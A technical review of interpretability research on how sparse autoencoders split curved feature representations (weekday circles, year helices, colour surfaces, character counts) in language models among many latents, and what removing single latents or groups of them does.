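In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for years, weekdays and colours lie near curves or curved surfaces, and SAEs divide each curve or surface among many overlapping latents. Nobody appears to have removed one of these latents on its own. The overlap suggests that removing one would usually change little, although some of the year latents may be exceptions.

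### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to search for features that need more than one dimension. They counted a feature only if no rotation could split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A weekday's position on a circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other.

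The search relied on SAEs' tendency to tile. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected many latents in the same plane, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. They grouped latents by cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

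Among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, three contained weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The largest component of variation was usually the feature's strength, which set the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's description of a manifold as a set of rays from the origin.

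There is some evidence that the weekday circle is a continuous representation rather than seven separate features. The seven weekday points have nothing between them, but when Mistral processed phrases that placed an event very early or very late on a given day, its activations moved towards the previous or the next day. This is close to Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so measuring its accuracy on these prompts after ablating the circles would show almost nothing.

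In the two larger models, the researchers changed the position on the circle at the token that names the day or month. They replaced everything else in that token's activation with its average, in case a backup pathway still carried the original value. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as effectively as replacing the whole activation. In layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new weekday led the original answer by 2.58 logits on average. The lead was 2.01 logits when they used the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents.

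The circle is therefore enough to determine the answer in these models. The researchers averaged away everything outside it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circle is necessary or what would happen if one of its tiles were missing.

### Moving along a curve

Bhalla and colleagues studied nine variables in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For most variables, they inserted different values into a fixed sentence and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations from the 420 weekday prompts, which also varied the time of day, formed a circle. Those from the 199 year prompts formed a helix, and those from about 900 colour codes formed a bowl-shaped surface that represents hue and lightness.

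They then steered the model by sorting the prompts for a variable into five to ten bins, averaging the activations in each bin, and moving the activation of a base prompt in small steps from one average to the next. As they moved it along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. For the year variable, they tracked the tokens 17 to 21, apparently the first two digits of a year. This tests whether the helix affects the century, but not whether the model uses the finer position that separates 1987 from 1988.

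Small steps keep the activation close to values that occur naturally. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, the company behind the Llama study, illustrates why this matters with a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along the curve for the car's position made the car travel smoothly over the hill. Moving it in a straight line between distant positions produced garbled images, and sometimes the car jumped to another place.

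Changing a single latent can also push an activation off its curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with individual latents is often ineffective or brittle, though they don't test the explanation.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE could represent a curve in several ways and still reconstruct it accurately. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- In **subspace capture**, a small, fixed group of latents is active all along the manifold, and their decoder directions span the flat space that contains it.
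- In **shattering**, each latent covers its own stretch, and the sets of latents active in different places are nearly disjoint.
- In **dilution**, many partly redundant latents cover the manifold, and the sets active at different values overlap heavily.

Formally, an SAE captures a manifold to precision ε if one group of latents can reconstruct every point on the manifold to within ε, and the group has no more latents than the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. That space has two dimensions for a circle and three for a helix, even though a single number gives the position on either.

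Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised procedure, which chooses latents one at a time, captures the manifold if three conditions hold. The dictionary must contain k latents whose directions exactly span the manifold's k-dimensional space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). The reconstruction error must be small, and the error in capturing the manifold is proportional to it.

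These conditions are strict. For a circle, they limit similarity to 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70° apart. Among any three lines through a point in a plane, at least two are at most 60° apart, so the theorem rules out even a third latent in the circle's plane. In the ten-unit example, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.81.

The idealised procedure can also give a latent a negative coefficient, which most SAEs can't. Two latents with non-negative activations can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three. A circle to one side of zero could avoid this problem, as might the cones that Engels and colleagues found. The theorem shows a case in which capture works but gives little reason to expect that training will produce it.

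Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why training may favour extra latents. If only one latent can be active for each point on a circle, the worst reconstruction error with ten evenly spaced latents is sin 18°, or 31% of the radius. With twenty it is 16%, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents.

They also prove that an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its activations can benefit from extra latents even when two would reconstruct the circle perfectly. For a point at 45° between two perpendicular latents, each needs an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of only 1, so the penalty falls by 29%. The proof doesn't apply to SAEs that keep only the K largest activations, so any extra latents in those need a different explanation.

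### A test with known manifolds

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size so that an SAE couldn't reduce its error by ignoring the small ones. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs had 512 latents and kept 3 to 25 of them active.

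For each manifold, the researchers picked the few latents whose directions explained most of its variation. They kept only those latents' activations and measured how well the result matched the manifold's true contribution. A score near 1 would indicate that the latents captured the manifold, provided there were no more of them than the manifold has dimensions.

The score peaked when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents shared the manifolds between them. When many more were active, several redundant latents fired at each point and individual latents became less specific. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that an SAE moves from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents increases.

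However, the peak at four probably doesn't mean that the manifolds are fully captured. The eight types of manifold need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so capturing four manifolds at once would usually take 10 or 11 active latents. Another of their measures, based on which latents fire together, separated the manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to this estimate.

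### Latents for years, weekdays and colours

For the Llama test, the researchers trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the activation. Most SAEs were limited to 64, 128 or 256 active latents, while the standard type used a sparsity penalty. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, a threshold that 16 of the 25 listed SAEs pass.

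No type achieved compact capture. As the researchers retained more latents, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, then levelled off. They interpret this as dilution.

The slow improvement is good evidence against capture, but it can't distinguish dilution from shattering, since a shattered manifold also needs many latents. The improvement is also averaged over manifolds and SAEs, which could hide a few manifolds that some SAE does capture. The stronger evidence for dilution is that tuning curves overlap and that latents fire together in some places but are mutually exclusive in others.

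The year latents are the most informative. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents in each SAE against the year. Most SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that fired every ten years, apparently in response to the last digit. The second kind isn't strictly a tile, because it responds at many separate points along the range. Together, the two kinds can identify a year such as 1987, since one narrows it down to the 1980s and the other to years that end in 7.

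For weekdays, the researchers sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the circle and coloured each point by its most active latent. Different latents were most active near different days. SAEs that keep the K largest activations divided the space by angle, while those with a standard sparsity penalty divided it with straight boundaries. Because the map shows only the most active latent at each point, it would look like a clean partition even if several others were almost as active.

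The researchers describe the colour latents' response to hue as mixed, with individual latents responding to more than one part of the range. Temperature is a simpler example in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other.

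The latents also depend on which SAE produced them. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions aligned only weakly across SAEs, but activations on a single manifold agreed closely. The manifold's overall shape is therefore more reliable than any particular way of dividing it into latents, and ablating the "Wednesday latent" in one SAE may not remove the same thing as ablating it in another.

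### What removing one latent should do

The three outcomes lead to different predictions for ablating a single feature. The predictions in the table's last column are deduced from the definitions, because Bhalla and colleagues report no such test.

| Outcome | Latents for one manifold | Which fire together | Expected effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | As many as its dimensions | All of them, at most values | A whole axis disappears along the entire manifold |
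| Shattering | Many | Almost none | One stretch of values disappears and the rest is intact |
| Dilution | Many | Those that cover the same stretch | One stretch becomes weaker or shifts slightly |

Single latents would matter most under capture. If two perpendicular latents capture a circle, removing one gives a mean squared error of 50% of the squared radius, compared with 4% to 7% for removing one of the ten units in the worked example. A later layer that still used the old readout would recover only one of two opposite values, whatever the true value was.

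If seven latents each represented a different weekday, removing the Wednesday latent would erase Wednesday and leave the other days intact. The average effect over all weekday mentions could still look modest, because only about one in seven would be affected.

In dilution, the other latents mainly duplicate the removed latent's direction. If three similar latents contribute equally to a point, removing one leaves about two-thirds of the vector's length and nearly the same direction. This would barely affect a later layer that needs only the direction, but it might affect one that depends on the length. If later layers use the manifold, this redundancy is passive compensation.

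The year latents could behave differently from the rest. If only one active latent encodes the decade, removing it on the input 1987 would leave the model unable to distinguish 1987 from 1977 or 1997. Removing the latent for the last digit would leave the decade intact, so the error should be less than ten years. Either removal might leave answers about the century unchanged. Since several latents may encode each part of the year, a test should check every year in the range and measure the error in years as well as the probability of the correct token.

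### Finding the rest of the family

Before removing a whole family, a researcher has to find its members. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent i as s_i = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and then fit the probability of each overall pattern s:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling J_ij measures whether latents i and j tend to fire together (positive) or exclude each other (negative) after accounting for all the other latents. For example, if latents A and B fire together only because each tends to fire with C, the coupling between A and B should be about zero.

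Capture should give positive couplings throughout a family, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture of both. A clustering algorithm therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign. The researchers then check whether the activations in each group have a low-dimensional shape.

They compared this method with four alternatives on colours, weekdays and temperature, using the three most relevant latents for each. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three variables most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. The researchers explain that latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and those that tile different parts of it need not point in similar directions.

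Yet Engels and colleagues found their circles by looking for latents with similar directions. The number of latents may explain the difference. When ten latents are spaced around a circle, each is similar to its neighbours, so a method that links similar pairs can connect them all, even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Three evenly spaced latents have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5, so the method would link none of them. A comparison that uses only three latents per variable therefore puts decoder similarity at a disadvantage.

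On an SAE with 32,768 latents, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group that the researchers hadn't looked for, for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

Goodfire also describes a curve of words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore". It lists 23 latents for this curve, and their automatic labels include words that begin with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and descriptions of triangles. A researcher who read the labels one at a time would be unlikely to guess that the latents were related to rhyme. Some of the latents may be in the group by mistake, and ablating the whole group on a rhyming task could help reveal this.

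Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution". The method should reveal clear families under capture or shattering, but the mixed couplings of dilution, which they found in Llama, make families harder to separate. Latents that respond to several variables make the groups even harder to distinguish.

Related concepts can also disrupt this kind of grouping. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested two other ways to group an SAE's latents, on synthetic data with 128 known features. When the features occurred independently, the groups recovered 60% and 65% of the features' variation on average. When some features tended to occur together, the figures fell to 41% and 59%. The method with the smaller drop accounts for the other latents when it compares two, as the Ising model does.

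### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Some newer methods avoid the grouping step by making each dictionary entry a small subspace. These include the block-sparse featurizers that found the whole loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues also tested them on synthetic sums of manifolds, where the block that best matched each manifold recovered 93% to 97% of its variation, compared with about 53% for a single latent of an ordinary SAE.

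On DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations most compactly. Even when the researchers allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

A method also has to allow contributions from several manifolds to add up, because a date such as "Tuesday 3 March 1987" involves a weekday, a month and a year at once. Some dictionaries represent an activation as a weighted average of stored points instead of a sum of directions, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that the stored points then represent combinations of values. One point might stand for Tuesdays in 1987, with no point for Tuesdays in general. Removing it would affect one combination and reveal very little about how the model represents weekdays or years.

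Block-sparse featurizers can still split a manifold between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that they recovered 77% of the variation in synthetic data, whether or not features tended to occur together, but split some manifolds between two blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. On real vision models, the researchers had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

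Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit language less well than images, but Dalili and Mahdavi report promising results with a similar method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The main contributors to Mistral's representation of months were 12 latents in an SAE, but only two groups in Dalili and Mahdavi's method. One of those groups contained the whole circle of months in calendar order. Removing a single group's subspace more than halved the total probability of month names where the model would normally predict one.

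They also tested how well a dictionary identifies a particular member of a family, such as the weekday a text mentions. In GPT-2, a classifier that used one six-dimensional group was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for one that used up to six latents from the best SAE. The grouped dictionary reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.6% or more for the SAEs, on a scale where zeroing the activations scores 0%.

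A larger unit can also combine variables that a researcher would want to separate. One group of features in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. Removing that group could impair the model's handling of all four, so a large effect would not show that the group represents weekdays specifically.

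## How dictionary size changes the tiling

The number of latents that cover a variable depends partly on how many latents the researcher gives the SAE. A larger dictionary could cover the same angles or years with more, narrower tiles, or it could keep the old tiles and use the extra latents for other features. The effect of removing one latent may differ between these cases, even though the network is the same. In toy experiments, tiles can multiply almost without limit under some conditions. Most of the evidence from real models suggests that this doesn't happen there, although some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

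### Why narrower tiles lower the loss

When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents and levelled off only after dozens. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, so the later decreases must come mostly from the sparsity penalty, which in these SAEs grows with the sum of the activations.

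The narrow code from the worked example gives the size of the gain. With n latents around a circle of radius 1, the total activation needed to reconstruct a point exactly, averaged over the circle, is

(n/π) · tan(π/n)

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can't fall below 1, which is what a single latent pointing straight at the point would need. Going from 4 latents to 8 therefore cuts the penalty by 17%, and going from 8 to 24 cuts it by another 5%. All the latents anyone could add after that would save less than 0.6%. (A trained SAE also accepts a small reconstruction error in return for a lower penalty, so its actual loss differs a little from this.)

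Extra latents soon stop lowering the loss much on a circle, but they keep helping for far longer on a higher-dimensional sphere. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, though very slowly. It scaled roughly as n^−0.05, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents lowered it by about 11%.

### Dividing a dictionary among features

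An SAE for a real network has to represent a huge number of features with one dictionary, so latents that tile one manifold are not available for anything else. To study this trade-off, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had proposed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

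Σ p_i · L_i(n_i)

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, n_i is the number of latents it gets, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature when it has n_i latents. The n_i add up to the dictionary size N. The model treats training as a search for the division of latents that minimizes this sum.

A manifold can use more than one latent, because each extra tile lowers its loss a little. One latent fully represents a yes-or-no feature, so a second would add nothing. If every feature were like this, the best dictionary of N latents would have one for each of the N most common features.

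To get exact results, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly. The loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of tiles it has, so a small β means that the loss keeps falling as tiles are added, but slowly.

Adding a latent to feature i then lowers the total loss by about p_i · β · n_i^−(1+β). When the latents are divided optimally, this saving is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Therefore, n_i is proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

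Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them gets about one, so feature i gets (D/i)^γ, and adding these up gives the dictionary size:

N = D^γ · (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows in proportion to D^(1−γ). Combining the powers of D makes N, the number of features found, proportional to the dictionary size D.

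If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a fixed number as terms are added. N is then proportional to D^γ, so the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Common manifolds account for a growing share of the latents as N increases. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.66, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about 4.5 times as many features. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature would take about 40% of the latents, and the ten most common together would take nearly 80%.

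A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others yes-or-no properties. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

### The uncertain value of α

The 0.6 figure is the middle of a range that Michaud and colleagues propose, but their measurement doesn't support it well. In SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, they ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured how steeply that frequency falls between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. On logarithmic scales, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They conclude that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

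They appear to have read the slope as −α, but in their formula frequency falls as i^−(1+α), so the slope should equal −(1+α). Slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 then give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. The model assumes that α is positive, but if we use these negative values anyway, α is below any possible β and the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size.

That isn't strong evidence that real SAEs are safe, because the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features, as Michaud and colleagues point out. A manifold covered by a thousand equal tiles that don't overlap would add a thousand latents with the same frequency, which would flatten the curve. A shallow slope could therefore result from heavy tiling.

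The paper also gives a more speculative estimate. If the features in a network correspond to the separate skills it learns as it grows, α should match the rate at which language models improve with size. Published values for that rate are 0.07 and 0.34. The table shows how much the choice between these values matters when β is 0.05.

| Basis for α | α | Features gained from ten times the latents |
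|---|---|---|
| Frequency slopes, using the model's formula | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| Language-model scaling, lower value | 0.07 | 9.6 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher value | 0.34 | 6.1 times |
| Frequency slopes, read directly as α | 0.6 | 4.5 times |

Measurements of whole SAEs don't settle the question either. In the model, the total loss falls as N^−α or N^−β, whichever is slower. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the corresponding exponent for reconstruction error at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs. The exponent varied from layer to layer and dipped in the middle of each network. It peaked about five-sixths of the way through, at a value within roughly 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI researchers had found at a similar depth in GPT-4. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.181 would mean that the smaller of α and β is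 about 0.18 at that depth, but it wouldn't show which is smaller. The comparison with the model is also loose, because the measured exponents describe reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents, without a sparsity penalty.

Zaher and colleagues found support for the assumption that geometry controls how fast the loss falls. They trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mainly affected how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Angles, years and character counts each vary along a single dimension, so by this measure they are unlikely to absorb thousands of latents, although the curves that represent them may bend through several more dimensions.

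### Evidence against runaway tiling

Every point on the hollow spheres is the same distance from the origin, but real features probably lie on manifolds like those Olah describes, where the distance varies with the feature's strength. When Michaud and colleagues sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions (so four latents for a circle). The SAEs had probably learned two latents for each axis, one for each direction, because a latent's activation can't be negative. Michaud and colleagues saw the same plateau with two types of SAE and consider it probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

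This is probably because of how the encoder works. In both types of SAE, a latent computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a high threshold makes the latent fire only near the centre of its tile. But a point of strength 2 that lies 60° from that centre gives the same weighted sum as a point of strength 1 at the centre, so no threshold can exclude the first and keep the second. A tile therefore can't stay equally narrow at every strength.

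If this explanation is right, the plateau may not occur in SAEs that keep only the K largest activations. These SAEs select latents by rank, and doubling the strength of the input doubles all the weighted sums without changing their order. This would fit what Bhalla and colleagues observed, which is that such SAEs divided the space around the weekday circle by angle. Nobody seems to have repeated the variable-strength experiment on these SAEs.

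The other main evidence comes from the decoder directions of real SAEs. If many latents crowd onto one manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, they found that the neighbour in these pairs was always dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

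Many of the surviving latents in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold during training and then lost one latent of each pair when the two got too close. A dead latent can't compensate for the ablation of its surviving neighbour, because its activation is zero.

The lack of live near-duplicates is good evidence that no simple loop has absorbed thousands of latents, but much weaker evidence about high-dimensional manifolds, where the toy SAEs kept adding tiles. On a flat circle, neighbouring latents have a similarity above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, so the test would miss a circle with ten or twenty tiles. In eight dimensions, more than 100,000 directions can fit without any two being that similar.

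The result was different for InceptionV1, where Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a very close neighbour. These latents could be finely tiling curve angles or some other manifold, but they could also be duplicates, as Michaud and colleagues note. A penalty on the sum of activations is the same for two identical latents at half strength as for one at full strength, so the penalty does little to remove duplicates. Tuning curves would help distinguish these explanations, since latents that tile curve angles should peak at slightly different angles, while duplicates should peak at the same one.

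The strength of the penalty also affects how far a dictionary divides its features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on a toy network with 64 hidden neurons and a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents, the number of features the SAEs found levelled off if the penalty was strong enough. It kept rising if the penalty was weak, because the SAEs were splitting single features into spurious pieces.

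### What larger dictionaries add in real models

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse overlapped with latents already there, so the stitched SAE was counting the same information twice.

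A larger dictionary adds new features and also divides old ones. In a well-known example of feature splitting, a smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE) had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Latents for continuous variables split too. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, an Alignment Forum post, reports splitting among the latents for weekdays, months and years across GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes.

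Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAEs that resembled several latents in a smaller one. In their example, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information. It also breaks the assumption in Michaud and colleagues' model that each latent serves one feature.

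Doubling the dictionary may barely improve reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, including eight pairs that differ in dictionary size but share the same design and target for active latents. Variance explained differs by at most 1.3 percentage points within each pair, and the larger SAE did slightly worse in three pairs. It is unclear from these figures whether the extra latents represent rare features or finer tiles.

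In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned character-count features with very similar tuning curves, including the gradual widening at higher counts. They call this tiling "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, because a count can't go below zero. A circular variable has no such starting point, so its tiles could be placed anywhere around the circle.

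They present the result as evidence that runaway tiling doesn't happen here, and the numbers support this. The character count is an extremely common feature, so the model with α = 0.6 and β = 0.05 predicts that it would take up a large share of the dictionary. But the ten count features are a tiny fraction of the 10 million latents, and the fraction would still be tiny if many other latents responded to the count in particular contexts.

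Noise in the representation may be one reason the tiles don't get narrower. Gurnee and colleagues note that their probes' typical error of about five characters is consistent with fairly wide tuning curves. A tile only two or three characters wide would often fire at the wrong count. The toy circles had no noise, so nothing stopped their tiles from shrinking.

### One ablation in a family of 10, 20 or 40

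If a larger dictionary leaves a family of tiles unchanged, as it mostly does for Haiku's counts, removing one tile should have about the same effect as before. If the family grows, the effect depends on whether the tiles become narrower or overlap more. In the worked example, adding tiles to the broad code makes them overlap more, because each still responds over half the circle, while adding tiles to the narrow code makes each one narrower.

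| Effect of removing one tile | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad code** | | | |
| Share of angles affected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Length lost at the tile's centre | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Largest error in the decoded angle | 14.5° | 6.4° | 3.0° |
| Mean squared error over the circle | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| **Narrow code** | | | |
| Share of angles affected | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Length lost at the tile's centre | 100% | 100% | 100% |
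| Largest error in the decoded angle | just under 36° | just under 18° | just under 9° |
| Mean squared error over the circle | 7% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the broad code, a larger dictionary reduces the damage from an ablation at every angle. With 40 tiles, an ablation moves the decoded angle by at most 3°, which most later computations could probably tolerate. In the narrow code, the signal still disappears completely at the missing tile's centre, but fewer inputs are affected. The average damage over all inputs falls in both codes, so the average again doesn't show this difference.

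Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution in Llama that resembles the broad code, since several latents cover the same values. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle resemble the narrow code.

Duplicates behave differently from both. If two identical latents share the work equally, removing one halves the length of their joint contribution and leaves its direction unchanged. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make a more general version of this argument. If one latent writes a vector x, and a larger dictionary replaces it with two that write αx and (1 − α)x, then any score that is proportional to a latent's vector shrinks by the same factors, although the total is still x. (Their α is just a fraction and has nothing to do with the α above.)

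Liu and Deng offer this as one possible reason for a difference between two models. When they looked for latents that strongly direct the next layer's attention, 53.82% passed their threshold in a Gemma 2 model whose SAEs had 16,384 latents, but only 9.75% passed in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs had 32,768. The models also differ in other ways, and Liu and Deng didn't test the explanation by changing the dictionary size within one model.

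Ablations are also hard to compare across dictionaries because researchers often ablate each latent at a token where it fires strongly, so the dictionary under test determines where they measure. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope dictionaries often select different tokens even for latents that they encode almost identically. When the researchers held the token fixed, the apparent difference between dictionaries largely disappeared. For a family of tiles, it would be safer to choose the values of the variable in advance, such as every tenth character count, and ablate the latents from each dictionary on the same inputs.

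### Splitting by context

A family can also grow without dividing the variable more finely. Gurnee and colleagues found three features in Haiku that respond to much the same stretch of the line, from about 20 to 45 characters, but in different contexts. One is active whatever the line width, another is more active on long lines, and a third is more active near the end of a line.

The effect of removing a feature therefore depends on which other features in its family are active. Thirty characters into a long line, both the general feature and the long-line feature should be active. If they contributed equally, removing either would halve their combined signal. On a short line, the general feature may be the only one of the three that is active. Removing it would then do more damage than on a long line, and removing the long-line feature would have no effect.

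The feature for the end of the line may matter most to behaviour, although it fires in fewer places. Haiku only has to decide whether to break a line when the line is nearly full, which is when this feature is active. A researcher who tested it on tokens in the middle of long lines could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

In absorption, a general feature stops activating whenever a more specific one fires, so no related latent is active to compensate if the specific one is removed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from splitting, in which several latents share a concept. Haiku's general count feature is active on lines of every width, which looks like splitting, but a researcher would need to check whether it stays active near the end of the line.

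*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to a common cause. At a minimum of the loss, latents must be able to switch off separately, so a dictionary can't easily keep both a broad latent and a narrower one that fires only when the broad one does. If that is right, researchers can't assume that a general latent will remain active as a backup when the dictionary grows.

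Before interpreting a single ablation, a researcher should record which other features in the family are active on each test input. The inputs should vary in line width and distance from the end of the line as well as in the count, because two features with the same tuning curve for the count may never fire on the same token.

### Why small effects do not add up

Adding up the effects of removing each tile separately understates the importance of the whole variable. In the broad code, the mean squared errors from the separate removals add up to 40% with 10 tiles, 20% with 20 and 10% with 40. In the narrow code, the total stays close to two-thirds. Removing the whole family at once destroys 100% of the signal in every case. With enough overlapping tiles, the effect of each ablation and the sum of those effects could both look negligible, even if the network depended completely on the variable.

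Removing the same stretch of the variable from each dictionary gives a fairer comparison. In the broad code, that means removing one tile out of 10, two adjacent tiles out of 20 or four out of 40. The length lost at the centre of the gap is 40%, 39% and 39%, and the largest error in the decoded angle is 14.5°, 13.8° and 13.6°. By contrast, the effect of removing one latent fell by a factor of four or more over the same range of sizes, even though the network and the importance of the angle stayed the same.

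## What ablation experiments have measured

The most direct test of how much one tile matters would remove one tile, then several neighbouring tiles, then the whole family, in the same network and for a continuous variable that the researchers control. Nobody appears to have run this test, but existing experiments each cover part of it. In several of them, removing one unit did little and removing a group did more, though there are clear exceptions. Some of the methods can also make a latent look more or less important than it is.

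### One latent compared with a group

The closest comparison for SAE latents comes from particle physics. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a transformer that sorts jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from a collision, into ten types. A jet's mass, which varies continuously, helps to tell the types apart.

Neeraj and Sarkar first removed latents one at a time and measured how far the ten output logits moved. For the latents that had looked most promising in a first round of tests, the average shift ranged from 0.007 to 0.87, which they consider small. They then removed whole groups. The jet mass group contained every latent whose correlation with mass was above a set threshold and stronger than its correlation with any other known quantity. Removing this group lowered accuracy, which was 74.6% in the intact network, by 8.1, 4.7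 and 6.4 percentage points in three SAEs. Removing random groups with the same number of latents and a similar total contribution lowered accuracy by only 1.3, 0.8 and 1.4 points.

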